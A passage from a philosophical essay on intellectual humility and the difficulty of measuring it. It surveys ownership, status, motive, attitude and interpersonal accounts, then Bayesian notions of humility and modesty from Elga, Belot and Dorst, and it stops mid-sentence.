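The memory example has another weakness. It shows that a consistent person will not *overestimate* her memory, but people can boast without overestimating anything. A man might know that his memory is at the 95th percentile, sincerely regret its limits, and still boast about it. It is hard to find an inconsistency in this. So I think Church is right that the account allows the combination, though how much this matters depends on how closely a definition has to follow ordinary speech. The consequence for measurement is fairly mild. Researchers would need separate scores for how people treat their limitations and how they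 treat their strengths, because they could not infer either from the other.

### Respect for other people

Another objection is that the account defines humility as a kind of attention to oneself, while psychologists often describe it as turning away from the self. Whitcomb and colleagues answer that this attention is occasional, and that someone who owns her limitations out of a love of knowledge will mostly be thinking about whatever she wants to know.

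The philosopher Maura Priest objects more specifically that we expect a humble person to listen, give others credit and avoid manipulating them, and the definition includes none of this. Baehr has two replies. The first is that respect and generosity are separate virtues, and we should not build the same good quality into two virtues without a reason. Respect and generosity tend to accompany humility because people who are uncomfortable with their limitations often compensate by worrying about prestige or refusing to admit mistakes.

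Baehr's second reply widens the idea of a limitation. A Wi-Fi outage limits what he can find out, although nothing is wrong with his mind. Other people's rights can also set limits. Suppose a student comes to a professor's office to challenge her arguments but struggles to express himself. If his efforts deserve a patient hearing, she has no right to dismiss them, however expert she is. This limits how she may use her intellect, and Baehr thinks she can show humility by accepting that limit.

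The first reply seems right to me, but the second weakens the account a good deal. The limitations on the original list were bad or insufficiently good things about a person, and a student's right to a hearing is not a defect in his professor. If every intellectual obligation counts as a limitation, owning one's limitations comes close to thinking and inquiring as one should. Whitcomb and colleagues rejected Samuelson and his co-authors' definition because it made humility that general.

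### Humility in the face of oppression

Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped slavery, recalled meeting religious Black people in the South who believed that God required them to wear their chains with meekness and humility. He thought this was nonsense. W. E. B. Du Bois later observed that slavery had turned courtesy into humility, which made people more useful to their owners. The philosopher Robin Dillon thinks that praising humility for its usefulness to others "borders on sinister", given how long people have recommended it to those beneath them. If humility is a virtue, it is puzzling that it is such bad advice for the oppressed.

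Whitcomb and colleagues concede a lot to this objection. They say that oppressors need humility far more than the oppressed, who have more use for courage, self-respect and pride, and that changing the laws may matter more than anyone's virtues. They also agree with Douglass about the trait, since too much of it can lead people to defer to those who mistreat them. But they regard such deference as servility and still defend the virtue. A humble person tries not to believe more than her evidence supports, which may help an oppressed person resist the conclusion that she is inferior. Humility can also keep a person's goals realistic. Their example is Daryl Davis, a Black musician who has gradually persuaded several members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it. Davis compares changing a Klansman's mind to losing weight, because both take time.

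This protects the virtue, but largely by definition, because any inappropriate act of humility is counted as servility instead. Someone who defers to a lecturer on the lecturer's own subject is humble, while someone who defers in the same words to a man who believes the Earth is flat is servile. An observer can tell the two apart only if she already knows who is right and who has power over whom. Even Whitcomb and colleagues are sometimes unsure, and they leave open whether the victims of horrific oppression should temper their rage, as Martin Luther King advised, or whether unrelenting rage is an appropriate response. This is a practical problem for any measure that relies on other people's ratings, since a slaveholder, for example, would surely have given Douglass a very low mark for humility.

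### Humility without open-mindedness

In *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness*, Peters, Turner and Battaly argue that humility doesn't require open-mindedness. People often treat the two as nearly the same, and some questionnaires count a willingness to revise one's beliefs as part of humility. Open-mindedness requires engaging seriously with other people's ideas and being willing to change one's own beliefs as a result, but they think a person can be humble without doing either. For example, a scientist working entirely alone can be humble when she gets an incredible result, admits that her experiment was badly designed, and fixes it.

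Their best example of someone who is humble without any willingness to revise her views is Allison Gornik, who befriended Derek Black, a prominent young white supremacist, at college. She admitted that she could not yet argue effectively against his views, did the research, and came back with evidence. He eventually renounced white supremacy. Gornik owned the gaps in her knowledge throughout, but she never considered that he might be right.

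One could object that Gornik was humble about her debating skills and not about her belief. Peters and colleagues therefore consider someone who is humble about the belief itself. She has masses of evidence that white supremacy is false, but notices that a few of her arguments are weaker than the rest. She owns this weakness by trying to lower her confidence a little. She may fail, since people can't adjust their confidence at will, but owning a limitation requires only that she care about it and try. Even if she succeeds, the change will be far too small to make her willing to give up the belief.

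If humility is owning one's limitations, someone who tries to lower her confidence and can't may be perfectly humble, even though she is still overconfident as measured by the calibration gap. On the accuracy view, that overconfidence makes her less humble.

Peters and colleagues still expect the two traits to go together in most people, so questions about revising beliefs provide some evidence of humility. But Gornik would score badly on them for refusing to reconsider something she knew. A researcher could make an exception for beliefs that people know to be true, but dogmatic people also think they know. To apply the exception fairly, the researcher has to find out who is right, and many of the questions where humility seems most valuable have no agreed answer.

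### What a measure would have to know

To measure humility on this account, a researcher needs to know what a person's limitations are, when she ought to attend to them, and what she ought to do about them. Tests can identify some limitations, such as gaps in knowledge or poor memory and arithmetic. It is much harder to establish that someone jumps to conclusions or never listens. Self-reports are least useful when the person is arrogant, because she leaves out the limitations she has not noticed.

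The second requirement is a problem for questionnaires, because some people have more chances to be humble than others. In *Developing intellectual humility*, Musholt et al. (2026) point out that a task can put everybody in the same situation. They describe a game in which children aged six to eight try to answer questions correctly and can pass a question to someone who knows more. The researchers counted how often each child did so, as a sign that the child realised how incomplete her knowledge was.

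Suppose two children play a game like this with twenty questions, and each knows the answers to twelve. The first child passes on six of the eight questions she can't answer, and on one that she can. The second passes on all twenty. If we measure humility by counting passes, the second child is almost three times as humble, with 20 against 7. If we instead check whether each decision fitted what the child knew, the first was right 17 times, relied on herself too much twice, and relied on herself too little once. The second was right eight times and relied on herself too little twelve times. Sorting the decisions this way fits the account much better than counting passes, because it separates arrogance from servility.

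Most existing measures are more like the count. Musholt and her co-authors note that someone who scores very high on them counts as humble even if she has so little confidence that it is bad for her. Church thinks this may already have misled people. Some clinicians have argued that some arrogance is necessary for mental health, and that humble people are more prone to depression. But if a researcher measures humility as the absence of arrogance, the humble group will also include servile people, and they may be the ones who are depressed.

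Most people are overconfident, which is one reason to agree with Simmons and colleagues that the average person does not fix the mean. Another is that an average depends on who is in the sample. If the average did fix the mean, a woman who moved from a firm of braggarts to a firm of timid people would go from servile to arrogant without changing. The average could also differ between countries. Musholt and her co-authors cite research in which people from countries such as India, China and Japan, where people tend to see themselves as more interdependent, judged their own knowledge more accurately than people from the United States and Western Europe did.

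Finding the ideal score by a better method and marking it on the scale would not help either. A person who is arrogant at work and servile at home could get that score because her opposite faults would cancel out. The right amount of humility also changes with the situation. Musholt and her co-authors observe that humility is useful when one needs information from other people, and less useful when one has to communicate one's expertise with authority. Humility may not even be a mean on a single scale. They distinguish mistakes about oneself, which lead to arrogance or self-deprecation, from mistakes about other people, which lead to dogmatism or gullibility. A person could be both gullible and arrogant, for instance if she trusted everything her favourite author wrote and thought she was brilliant for having read it.

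To measure humility as a virtue, a researcher would also need to know people's motives. Musholt and her co-authors suggest borrowing a scheme from research on motivation to find out whether someone behaves humbly to get closer to the truth, avoid believing falsehoods, look good, or avoid looking bad. This might identify the greedy manager, if he answered honestly.

No amount of data about the person can settle what the appropriate response is. Musholt and her co-authors doubt that anyone can locate the mean without controversial assumptions about what is valuable, and they ask whether a psychology of humility as a virtue can be value-free. In the children's game, scoring the second child as too dependent twelve times relied on one such assumption, that children should answer for themselves when they can. Passing all twenty questions to the helper is the best strategy if the helper is always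 right and only correct answers count, but a poor one if the point of the game is to learn to answer them.

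## The views that place humility in motives and in dealings with others

On the ownership view, a greedy manager who owns his limitations in order to get promoted is humble, though not virtuously so. Other philosophers think his motive means he isn't humble, or would first want to know how he treats his staff. Humility is harder to measure on their accounts than on the accuracy view, because researchers can check an answer against a key but can't check the motive for giving it that way.

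### Caring little about status

The philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood begin by contrasting humility with fourteen vices of pride, including snobbishness, domination and self-complacency. They think that contrasting it with just two of them, vanity and arrogance, gives a fair approximation of humility. A vain person cares too much about what people think of her, because their regard makes her socially important. An arrogant person believes she is superior and infers from this that she is entitled to things she isn't. Whitcomb and colleagues summarise intellectual humility on this view as an unusually low concern for one's own intellectual status and entitlements. Roberts and Wood would add that this concern must be low partly because of a strong love of knowledge.

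Roberts argues for the view in an essay for Big Questions Online, *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* He imagines an insurance salesman who tells everyone how abominable he is at his job, and a newspaper editor who tells everyone how glorious she is at hers. Both may be right, but neither seems humble, because they are preoccupied with their own worth. He contrasts them with the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who criticised claims from his own earlier lectures as if an anonymous philosopher had made them. Moore would also announce that he was skipping to the next stage of an argument because he didn't know how to get there. Roberts thinks that concern for status gets in the way of learning, since someone who hears a correction as a threat to her standing will defend herself instead of considering it.

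Researchers can use this explanation to make predictions. For example, in the discussion below the essay, Church's co-author Justin Barrett hypothesizes that children may lose some humility in adolescence because they start to care more about status. A researcher could test this by following the same children for several years.

Whitcomb and colleagues object with the example of Professor P, an extremely talented philosopher who knows how talented he is. He is so obsessed with the truth that he never thinks about status or entitlement. But when someone points out a mistake he has made, he tries to justify it, cover it up or explain it away. He therefore seems to lack humility despite his low concern for status and entitlement.

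A defender of the status view might doubt that someone like Professor P is possible, because a person who cared only about the truth should be glad to lose a false belief. Roberts remarks in the Big Questions Online discussion that people hide their motives even from themselves to keep a good opinion of themselves, which he counts as a kind of pride. Professor P could be doing the same with his mistakes. But if we treat every cover-up as proof of a hidden concern for self-importance, no case could count against the account. Professor P may instead be so sure of his arguments that he assumes his critics have misunderstood them. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Humility as Attitude*, describes people rather like this, who don't think of themselves as special but are too dogmatic to listen to criticism. Such people are common enough to suggest that low concern for status isn't sufficient for humility.

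The other counterexample is a woman who owns her limitations out of a love of knowledge. She works in a male-dominated profession that marginalises people without status, and her family relies on her, so she knows they would all suffer if she stopped caring about her standing. Whitcomb and colleagues think she is humble, so they conclude that low concern for status isn't necessary for humility either.

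Defenders of the status view have a better reply here. Wood and Roberts (2023) distinguish a concern for self-importance, which complete humility would exclude, from a healthy concern for one's importance as a person. The philosopher Alexander Pruss, commenting on Roberts's essay, says a humble person can care about status as a means to something else, as the apostle Paul did when he used his Roman citizenship. The woman can say she cares about status in this way too. The view needs some such qualification anyway. G. F. Schueler defended a similar account on which a modest person doesn't care at all whether her accomplishments impress people, and Woodcock (1999) replied that such a person looks "less virtuous than sociopathic".

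The qualification makes the trait harder to measure. A questionnaire could ask how much it matters to someone that colleagues recognise her work, but this woman and a vain man might give the same answer. Ratings by colleagues would help detect the more visible forms of vanity. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) includes modesty versus vanity among its scale's four dimensions, and reports adequate agreement between people's own ratings and those of informants. But colleagues who see the woman ask for credit may not know why she wants it. A better test would check whether people work as hard on a question when they can gain no status from it because nobody will find out who answered it.

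### Underrating oneself

Roberts's humble person may know exactly how good she is, but Julia Driver thinks a modest person can't. In the version of her account that Woodcock reviews, modesty is a disposition to underestimate one's own worth to a limited extent, despite the available evidence. Driver doesn't think humility requires this, but other philosophers have often treated her account as an account of humility too.

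The best argument for Driver's account is that it explains why "I am modest" sounds self-undermining when "I am compassionate" doesn't. If modest people fail to appreciate their own good qualities, they should also overlook their modesty. The account also distinguishes modesty from false modesty, in which someone knows how good she is and plays it down. Driver can accept a virtue that requires a mistake because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), she counts a trait as a virtue if it generally has good effects, and some mistakes might.

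One problem case for this account is Albert, a physicist who is the third best in the world but believes he is the fifth best and brags about it to his colleagues. Driver says that Albert is modest but that his modesty isn't functioning normally. Woodcock agrees with Schueler that this is hard to believe, since Albert might be a complete braggart who is careless at arithmetic. Schueler also points out that if modesty matters because of its social effects, undetected false modesty should be just as good. Tanesini adds the case of a brilliant scientist who knows how important her discovery is and is delighted with it, but isn't arrogant. Together these cases make it very implausible that humility consists in underrating oneself, whatever they show about modesty.

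Driver's account does produce a number, which for Albert is 5 − 3 = 2 places of underestimation. This resembles the signed overconfidence score, except that the ideal is slight underconfidence instead of zero. Because the modest person underrates herself in spite of the evidence, a researcher should show people their results before asking how good they are. The researcher should also ask privately, and perhaps pay for accuracy, so that nobody gains by faking modesty. Even then, Albert would get the same score as a physicist who never boasts, and the researcher would have to ask their colleagues which of them brags.

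### What an attitude is for

Tanesini thinks that humility depends less on what people believe about themselves than on why they like or dislike parts of their own minds. She uses "attitude" as social psychologists do, to mean an overall like or dislike built up from experience. Someone who has felt ill several times after eating a certain food comes to dislike it, and then avoids it without reviewing the reasons. People have such attitudes to their own memory, reasoning and opinions.

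Attitudes also serve different needs, which psychologists call their functions. Some help a person know and understand things, some express her values, some protect her self-esteem, and some help her fit in with a group. On Tanesini's account, intellectual humility is a cluster of strong attitudes to one's own intellect that serve the need for knowledge and express a commitment to things like truth. Its two parts are modesty, which is valuing one's successes for what they contribute to knowledge, and self-acceptance, which is caring about one's limitations because they get in the way of knowledge. Arrogant people's attitudes protect their self-esteem, while self-abasing people have adopted the low opinion they think others have of them. Tanesini therefore denies that humility is a midpoint between arrogance and self-abasement. Tanesini (2024), in *Precis*, still bases humility on attitudes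 motivated by the need for knowledge.

Her best argument compares two people who make the same mistake for different reasons. Both trust their failing memories, don't write down their appointments, and miss some meetings. One has made an honest error. The other relies on her memory because she thinks her recall impresses people. Only the second seems vain, but both are equally wrong about themselves, so they would get the same calibration score.

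Tanesini can also deal with both counterexamples. Professor P has modesty without self-acceptance. Tanesini thinks that a person can have one without the other, although the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes tends to bring them together. The woman is not immodest in seeking the recognition she deserves if her aim is to keep her self-respect or to correct a failure in how her community shares knowledge. Tanesini says much the same of a politician who needs people to respect her views to win an election and carry out good policies.

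She says her claim about humble people is empirical and still needs testing, and suggests using psychologists' existing methods for measuring attitudes, such as implicit attitude tests. In a common version, people press keys to sort words as fast as they can, and the researcher compares their speed when words about themselves share a key with pleasant words with their speed when those words share a key with unpleasant ones. With words about reasoning or memory, such a test might show how strongly someone likes their own intellect.

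But it would not show what purpose the liking serves. Tanesini describes two people who are both fond of their problem-solving ability, one because it has helped her find things out and the other because it makes him feel good about himself. They could easily get the same score. Giving them a long series of problems with mixed results would be more informative. If his attitude protects his self-esteem, he should blame his failures on bad luck, whereas she should come to think less of her ability.

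*Epistemic Virtues and Vices as Attitudes*, a response to Tanesini's work, suggests that some current measures capture the disposition to own one's limitations better than they capture virtuous humility. It also warns that a definition without interpersonal features or a motivation to learn could include vicious forms of the trait.

### Treating other people as thinkers

As Baehr reports her account, Maura Priest holds that humility is fundamentally respect for other people's intellectual autonomy, and that nobody can describe it adequately without mentioning people other than the one who has it. Such respect would explain why we expect humble people to listen, give credit and avoid manipulation. It would also explain why Priest finds it "painfully unfitting" to call Toby a sweet, humble guy and then add that he is an asshole.

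Baehr replies that respect is a separate virtue. Ballantyne thinks that humility is a way of managing evidence, and that its effects on other people are not part of humility itself.

Priest's account explains well what is wrong with Professor P. He doesn't think he is entitled to disrespect anyone, but by covering up his mistakes he misleads colleagues who rely on his arguments and makes it harder for them to judge for themselves. The explanation fails if he is alone in his study and explains the mistakes away only to himself. He seems no humbler in that case, which supports Ballantyne. The woman is an easy case, because she can want status and still listen to everyone.

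Of the four accounts, this one is the easiest to observe. A researcher could record two people discussing something they disagree about, count how often each interrupts, and check whether each gives credit for good points and can restate the other's argument in a form the other accepts. She could also ask each person how the other treated them. But good listening can have causes other than humility. The geneticist Barbara McClintock recalled that when the turn to molecular genetics made her colleagues lose interest in her work, she stopped trying to offer her opinion, listened to the others, and learned a lot. Roberts sees humility in this, but someone who was merely discouraged might have been just as quiet.

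### One act, several motives

People can admit a mistake for different reasons. A scientist who says in a meeting, "You're right, I made a mistake," may want the result to be correct. She may also be afraid of the person who found the mistake, want to avoid an argument, or have noticed that her institute promotes people who admit their errors. Bad behaviour can have different motives too. Roberts points out in the Big Questions Online discussion that people talk nonsense to impress others, but also out of contempt for their audience, or for a living, as a fortune-teller might. Of these motives, humility would remove only the desire to impress.

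Collecting more acts of the same kind doesn't help. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely on that explanation. If a humble person and a frightened one would each admit a mistake to the boss nine times out of ten, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a hundred admissions leave the researcher exactly as unsure as before. She needs situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour:

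| Situation | Humility | Fear of the boss | Politeness | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss points out the mistake in a meeting | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| A junior colleague points it out in private | Admits it | May not | Admits it | May not |
| Only the scientist has noticed it | Corrects it | May not | May not | May not |
| Admitting it would cost her a promotion | Admits it | May not | May not | Hides it |

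If humble people admit mistakes to junior colleagues nine times in ten, and frightened people only three times in ten, each admission multiplies the odds of humility over fear by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Three independent admissions multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Tanesini uses cases like the one in the last row to argue that the greedy manager can't be humble at all. Even in a company that values humility, some admissions amount to admitting incompetence. A humble person would make them anyway, but the manager would keep quiet. Similarly, a student who cares only about grades would give herself too high a mark if self-assessment counted toward her grade. If Tanesini is right, we could eventually identify a person's motive from a wide enough range of acts, though not from a single one.

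Whitcomb and colleagues could reply that owning a limitation means admitting it when appropriate, and that it isn't always appropriate. Tanesini accepts part of this, since she doesn't expect humble people to reveal their limitations to people they suspect of meaning them harm. An admission may be far riskier for the woman in the male-dominated profession than for the men she works with. If she keeps quiet where they speak up, a test based on risky admissions would make her look less humble than them, unless the researcher allowed for the difference in risk. A calculating person who suspects he is taking such a test also has a reason to admit everything. And many people have mixed motives, like the students Tanesini describes, who care about both grades and understanding.

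How much the motive matters depends partly on what one thinks virtues are for. *Intellectual Humility and the Ends of the Virtues (2017)* argues that disputes about what humility is mask a deeper disagreement about the purpose of virtues. Roberts holds that virtues are ways of being an excellent human being and have value beyond their good results, so he can't leave motives out. An institute that only wants its scientists to report errors could settle for a record of what they do. But it would still have a practical reason to ask about motives, because scientists who admit errors out of fear of one boss may stop when that boss leaves.

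## The view that humility is a property of a person's probabilities

Some philosophers define humility purely in terms of probability, without reference to motives. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, calls a person epistemically humble if they have some doubt that the right sort of evidence would eventually make their opinions converge on the truth. Dorst, in *Evidence*, calls a person modest if they are uncertain what opinions their evidence supports. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, says that a person expresses epistemic humility about a claim by admitting that they don't know whether it is true.

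Skipper points out that he, Elga and Dorst all use their words as technical terms, and he refers readers interested in the ordinary trait to Whitcomb and colleagues. So the technical definitions are not rival theories of what makes Mary humble when she says "I don't know that book," and a person who meets Elga's definition but is still arrogant is not a counterexample to it. But the definitions are exact enough to prove things about, and each comes with a quantity that one might hope to measure.

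### Being sure of reaching the truth

Suppose someone will toss a coin forever, and Mary wonders whether it will ever "settle", meaning that from some point on it always lands the same way. No finite number of tosses can answer this, since a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row may still land tails. Mary starts with a credence of 0.5 that the coin is fair and will never settle. If it does settle, she thinks the probability is 1/2 that it is stuck from the start, 1/4 that it behaves like a fair coin for one toss and then sticks, 1/8 that it does so for two tosses, and so on. She thinks it is equally likely to stick on heads or tails. She is a Bayesian, which here means that her credences obey the laws of probability and she revises them by conditionalization. After each toss, she discards the possibilities it rules out and scales up the rest in proportion.

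In 1953, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem which implies that someone like Mary must expect her credence to approach the truth. Before the first toss, she must assign a probability of 1 to the claim that her credence in settling will approach 1 if the coin settles and 0 if it doesn't. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same is true of every other hypothesis about the sequence to which she assigns a probability.

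In Mary's case the reason is fairly simple. If the coin sticks on heads, each further head halves the probability that a fair coin would have produced what she has seen, so she grows ever surer that it has settled. If the coin is fair, a long run of heads may mislead her for a while. But a run takes her credence in settling above 0.5 only if it is at least two tosses longer than the whole sequence of tosses before it, and such runs become improbable so quickly that she is certain there will be only finitely many.

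Some sequences would still keep Mary from ever making up her mind. Suppose that the third toss lands tails and the next five land heads. Her credence that the coin has settled or will settle is then 0.57, and a single tail lowers it to 0.004. Nine more tails raise it back to 0.57, and a single head lowers it again. If every run were two tosses longer than all the earlier tosses combined, she would keep changing her mind forever, although the coin never settles. She gives all such sequences together a probability of zero.

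Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty is a form of arrogance and that Bayesianism requires it ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He proves that on questions like Mary's, infinitely many sequences would defeat any given Bayesian, and that any opening run of tosses could continue into one of them. A Bayesian is open-minded about the question if further tosses could always push her credence to 0.5 or more and could always push it below 0.5. For open-minded Bayesians, he proves that the defeating sequences are "typical", a term from topology that can be explained with a game. Two players take turns to extend the sequence, each adding as many tosses as they like. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can make sure that the finished sequence belongs to it, whatever the first player does. Against Mary, the second player can do this by adding, on every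 turn, a run long enough to fool her and then one toss that corrects her.

Belot objects that Mary isn't allowed to suspect that she might fail on these sequences. He doesn't blame her for failing, since any open-minded method of guessing fails on typical sequences, whether or not it uses probabilities. It seems sensible to think that one has chosen a good method and that it still has some chance of failing, but a Bayesian can't coherently think both here. She also has to be exactly as confident about this question as about a much easier one, such as how strongly a coin favours heads. She may admit that she might fail only where the evidence could never distinguish the hypotheses, as when she is asked to tell from the tosses whether the coin is a nickel or a dime.

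Belot argues that we can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched, the way we might dismiss the possibility that we are all dreaming. A sceptic imagines that the truth is hidden from us, but Mary sees every toss, and sooner or later the tosses rule out every false hypothesis about which sequence it is.

He gives a further example, about calibration. A forecaster announces each day the probability of snow on the next. If she is a Bayesian, she must be certain that in the long run her forecasts will match the frequency of snow, both on the days when she says 50 per cent or more and on the days when she says less. But it could snow on exactly the days when she says less than 50 per cent, and Belot shows that every Bayesian forecaster fails on typical sequences. We would therefore learn nothing by asking an ideal Bayesian whether she will be well calibrated, because she has to say yes.

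### Giving up an axiom

Elga replies that the argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity. This axiom says that if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another and can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it because of cases like a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, where each ticket must have the same probability of winning. Some ticket is certain to win, so the axiom requires these probabilities to add up to 1. But their sum is infinite if each is above zero, and zero if each is zero. De Finetti thought a reasonable person could regard such a lottery as fair, so he required probabilities to add up only over finitely many possibilities.

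*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, describes an example that Elga uses. In their version, a coin changes its bias once. It lands heads either 10 per cent of the time before the change and 90 per cent afterwards, or the other way round, and Mary gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Something like de Finetti's lottery picks the moment of the change, so she is certain that it will happen but gives a probability of zero to its happening by any particular toss. She wants to know whether the long-run share of heads will be 10 or 90 per cent. If she has seen about 90 per cent heads so far, she concludes that the coin hasn't changed yet and that the answer is 10 per cent. But in any sequence whose long-run share is 10 per cent, she will eventually have seen about 10 per cent heads, and will then be almost certain that the answer is 90. On Elga's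 analysis, Mary can be certain in advance that she will end up convinced of the wrong answer. The laws of probability, without the extra axiom, allow this fairly extreme kind of humility.

Cisewski and colleagues deny that she is humble, because at every stage she is sure that the change is still to come and is therefore confident that her current answer is right. They also describe a variant in which the coin is fair before the change, regardless of what happens later. In that case her credence stays at 0.5 forever, so the theorem does fail, but she knows from the start that no amount of tossing will teach her anything. They don't think that is a reasonable state.

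Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same people, call a credence deceptive if every sequence that keeps it from reaching the truth would take it to certainty in a falsehood. They count Elga's example as deceptive. A person with a deceptive credence becomes certain of something whatever happens, and being certain of a falsehood feels to her exactly like being certain of a truth. If she has to make a long series of decisions that depend on the hypothesis, she will eventually act on her certainty in every one, just as she would if she had given no probability to being deceived. Gong and colleagues conclude that she isn't modest in any ordinary sense.

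Nielsen and Stewart defend Elga in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. They think Belot needs only the premise that this kind of modesty is sometimes permissible, whereas Cisewski and colleagues attack the claim that it is obligatory. They think Simon Huttegger and Brian Weatherson misread Belot in a similar way. An obligation to give every typical set of sequences some probability would be absurd, because it would forbid people to believe that a coin is fair. Someone who believes a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach one half, but in the topological sense almost no sequences do this. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with Huttegger's suggestion that topology has nothing to do with how confident people should be, but prefer Elga's reply because it works even if topology does matter.

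They seem to be right about Belot. He complains that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty, but he never says that everyone must have it. But one of their results makes this modesty look very unlike a trait. They prove that for any ordinary assignment of probabilities to finite runs of tosses, there is a credence function that agrees with it about all those runs and also gives a positive probability to every typical set of sequences on which it would fail. So a person who is humble in Elga's sense and a person who isn't could agree about everything that anyone could ever observe, and no bet that anyone could settle would tell them apart.

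Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard, on which modesty depends on whether people can settle their disagreements by looking at the same evidence. Suppose that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Ann's credence that it favours heads is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If they watch 30 tosses together and see 20 heads, both of them multiply their odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024:

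Ann: 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 to 1, a credence of 0.9999

Bob: (1/9) × 1,024 ≈ 114 to 1, a credence of 0.991

The gap between them has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.009. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this result. If two people accept countable additivity and agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that their largest disagreement about any event will approach zero as they share more observations. Cisewski and colleagues suggest that a state of opinion is more modest if shared evidence could reconcile it with a wider range of rival opinions. Their example of immodesty is a man who thinks every morning that the world will very probably end that afternoon, because ordinary evidence could reconcile him only with people who think the same.

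Elga claims in *Bayesian humility* that dropping countable additivity doesn't leave Bayesians more open to the charge of being too subjective. Cisewski and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Without the axiom, two investigators can grow surer of contrary hypotheses as they share more data, whatever the data are. The standard Cisewski and colleagues propose is also much closer to something observable. A researcher could show people who disagree the same thirty tosses and see how much their probabilities change. This would measure responsiveness to evidence, which is only part of what most people mean by humility, but at least people could differ in it.

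### Being unsure what the evidence supports

Dorst's kind of modesty can apply to a single judgement, without endless sequences. He shows the reader pictures of two spoons and asks which is longer. Suppose you are 0.7 confident that it is the top one. You know that you can misjudge such things, so perhaps it should be obvious to you that the top one is longer, or perhaps its shape has misled you. You leave open that your evidence really supports 0.6 or 0.8, and Dorst calls this higher-order uncertainty modesty. You are worried about misjudging what your evidence supports, which is different from being wrong about the spoons. Dorst (2018) points out in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads isn't overconfident if it lands tails.

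He thinks people need this modesty to take disagreement seriously. Suppose your colleague Disa has looked at the same spoons and isn't confident that the top one is longer. If you were certain that the evidence supported 0.7, you would also be certain that Disa had misjudged it, and you could ignore her. But you shouldn't ignore her, so you shouldn't be certain what the evidence supports. Modesty isn't enough, though, because Disa's opinion should also make you less confident about the spoons themselves. It can do so only if your view of what the evidence supports guides your view of the spoons.

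How exactly should it guide you? The obvious rule is called Reflection. It says that if you learn that the evidence supports a credence of t in some claim, t should be your credence in it:

P(p | P(p) = t) = t

P stands for the credences that the evidence supports, whatever they are, and the vertical line means "given that". Dorst proves that anyone who follows this rule must be certain that the evidence does not warrant modesty. He illustrates the problem with a panel of two people, you and Imani, who have the same evidence. One of you is "the expert", the person whose credences are the ones the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you are 0.5 confident that she is. Suppose you learn that the expert is 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert. According to Reflection, you should be 0.5 confident of this too. But Imani is certain that she is the expert, so the expert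 must be you, and your credence that Imani is the expert should fall to zero.

The rule fails because learning what the expert thinks can tell you something that the expert didn't know. It can also fail in the other direction. Dorst (2018) constructs a small model of his own attitude to the thesis of his paper. He is confident of it, but he has been confident of other papers' theses and later found that the arguments weren't so good. In the model the evidence supports one of two credences, and he spreads his own over four possibilities:

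| Is the thesis true? | Credence the evidence supports | Probability he gives this case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.15 |

His credence in the thesis is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.7, and his credence that the evidence supports exactly 0.7 is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. If he learned that the evidence does support 0.7, his credence in the thesis should rise to 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, whereas under Reflection it would stay at 0.7. He would have learned that his arguments are as good as he had hoped, which is a reason to be more confident in the thesis.

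Dorst replaces Reflection with a weaker rule, Trust. In its simple form it says that if you learn that the evidence supports a credence of *at least* t, yours should be at least t:

P(p | P(p) ≥ t) ≥ t

The full version applies the same rule after any further piece of information. The Imani case is no longer a problem, because if you learn that the expert is at least 0.7 confident that Imani is the expert, the expert must be Imani, and your credence rises to 1, which is at least 0.7. Dorst shows that Trust allows a lot of modesty, since a person can follow it while being almost evenly divided between many different credences. He also proves that looking at free evidence before deciding what to do is always worthwhile exactly when Trust holds. Trust has a drawback, because it implies that whenever you should be certain of something, you should also be certain that you should be.

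Trust also limits how far apart a person's two levels of opinion can be. If you are 0.9 confident that you should be at least 0.9 confident of something, your credence in it must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Serious doubts about how confident you should be force your credence towards the middle. For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.4 to "I should be at least 0.6 confident" and 0.4 to "I should be at most 0.4 confident" must have a credence between 0.24 and 0.76.

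This is a problem for Hazlett's Julia, who goes on believing in God while suspending judgement about whether her belief is reasonable. If her doubts are like the ones just described, she can't remain 95 per cent sure that God exists. Dorst lists Hazlett among the philosophers who allow a mismatch between a person's beliefs and her opinions about whether those beliefs are reasonable. Hazlett could reply that suspending judgement means having no view, which differs from giving the alternatives middling probabilities. Dorst's models can't represent this difference because they assume that there is a precise probability for everything.

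### Another sense of "immodest"

In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis called a method "immodest" if it recommends itself over its rivals, and philosophers such as James Joyce, who assess credences by their accuracy, have kept the word. Under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, every coherent set of credences is immodest in this sense, because a person who holds them expects them to score better than any others. This kind of immodesty can't be a vice, because it is true of everyone with coherent credences, however arrogant or humble they are.

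Dorst notes that Lewis's sense is independent of his own, and his four-case model shows how a person can be modest in one sense and immodest in the other. In that model he expects 0.7 to do better than any other fixed number. But suppose he could hand the decision to somebody who would announce whatever the evidence really supports, which might be 0.7 or 0.6. The expected penalty is then

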